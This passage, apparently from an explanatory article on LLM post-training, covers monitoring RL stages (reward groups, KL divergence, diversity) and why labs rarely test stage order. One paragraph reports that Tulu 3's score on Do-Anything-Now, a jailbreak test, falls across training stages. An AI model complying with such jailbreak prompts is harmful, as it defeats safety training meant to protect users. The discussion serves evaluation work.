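For right-or-wrong rewards, the team should count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. Many all-wrong groups at the start of RL suggest that the model needs more preparation, while many all-correct groups suggest that it needs harder prompts. If the team draws 64 answers to some of the failed prompts and a few are correct, larger groups may be enough, without a change in the stage order.

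The team should measure the model's KL divergence from both the model at the start of the current stage and the original SFT model, because each stage may change the model only a little while the total divergence keeps growing. Divergence tends to grow with response length, so divergence per token is a useful second measure.

Fast growth in KL divergence is more worrying when the reward barely rises. Lambert and colleagues found that allowing more divergence did not necessarily increase the reward on GSM8K or MATH, and that average scores across all tests usually fell as divergence grew. When they tried a higher learning rate for the 70B model, the divergence could rise sharply early in training, and the average score dropped noticeably. Lowering the learning rate is therefore a sensible first response, and it takes much less work than changing the stage order.

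Output diversity matters most just before an RL stage. A drop during the last stage may be harmless if users want consistent answers. To compare diversity before and after each stage, the team should sample the same prompts at the same temperature both times.

An average score can hide the loss of a skill. On Do-Anything-Now, a test of prompts designed to get around safety training, Tulu 3's 8B model scored 88.3 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. Its score on XSTest, which also checks that the model answers harmless requests that sound unsafe, rose from 90.4 to 92.4 and then 93.3 over the same stages. A team that looked only at its average safety score would see a much smaller decline.

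If a problem persists after the team has tried several reasonable settings, the stage order becomes a more likely cause, and swapping stages is easier to justify.

### Why teams rarely test whole recipes

The compute required only partly explains why so few experiments test stage order. Kang and colleagues used over a million GPU hours to study SFT and RL, about nine times the estimated amount for nine RL runs on a 405B-parameter model. How developers organize their work also makes these experiments difficult.

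Kang and colleagues describe a widespread practice of optimizing SFT and RL separately, with teams aiming mainly for high scores after SFT. A group responsible for the SFT score has little reason to accept a lower one, even if that would improve the finished model. Testing a different order would require several groups to redo their work, and perhaps no group is responsible for the order.

In the Interconnects review, Nathan Lambert argues that a company's organization chart shapes its recipe, although this is never explicit in papers. He sees this in the difference between fully open recipes and the more complex ones from industry. Ai2 kept three stages for OLMo 3 partly because its organization had hardly changed since Tulu 3. It added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding around DeepSeek-R1's, an approach Lambert considers easier but with less potential. A published order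 may therefore reflect what an organization could manage, even if nobody had found that order to be the best.

Groups also work in parallel to save time. Nvidia attributed its trouble with mismatched teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra to this parallel work. Swapping the order of stages would make parallel work even harder, because each group would need to prepare data and settings for a model that another group had not yet trained.

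Finbarr Timbers says he has often seen recipes collapse when a team changed too many things at once. Lambert similarly describes an established recipe as fairly stable but hard to rebuild from scratch, so teams keep adjusting its parts. Adjusting parts is a sensible way to improve a model on a deadline, but it favours the existing order. A new order will probably look worse at first because nobody has spent months tuning it.

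Outsiders have difficulty testing a stage order themselves. Lambert says that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study. Timbers gives the example of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, whose developers recommend changing the sampling temperature in opposite directions during training. Without controlled runs, readers cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models, the data or the stages around RL.

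Independent tests would take much less compute if labs released intermediate checkpoints. Lambert wants Nvidia to release its teacher models so that others can study distillation without retraining them. For Tulu 3, Ai2 has already released the SFT checkpoint, the preference data, the reward model and the training code. An outside team could use these to run the missing experiment, with RLVR before DPO. At 8B, one run at the published training lengths would take about 600 GPU hours, not counting tuning or repeated seeds.
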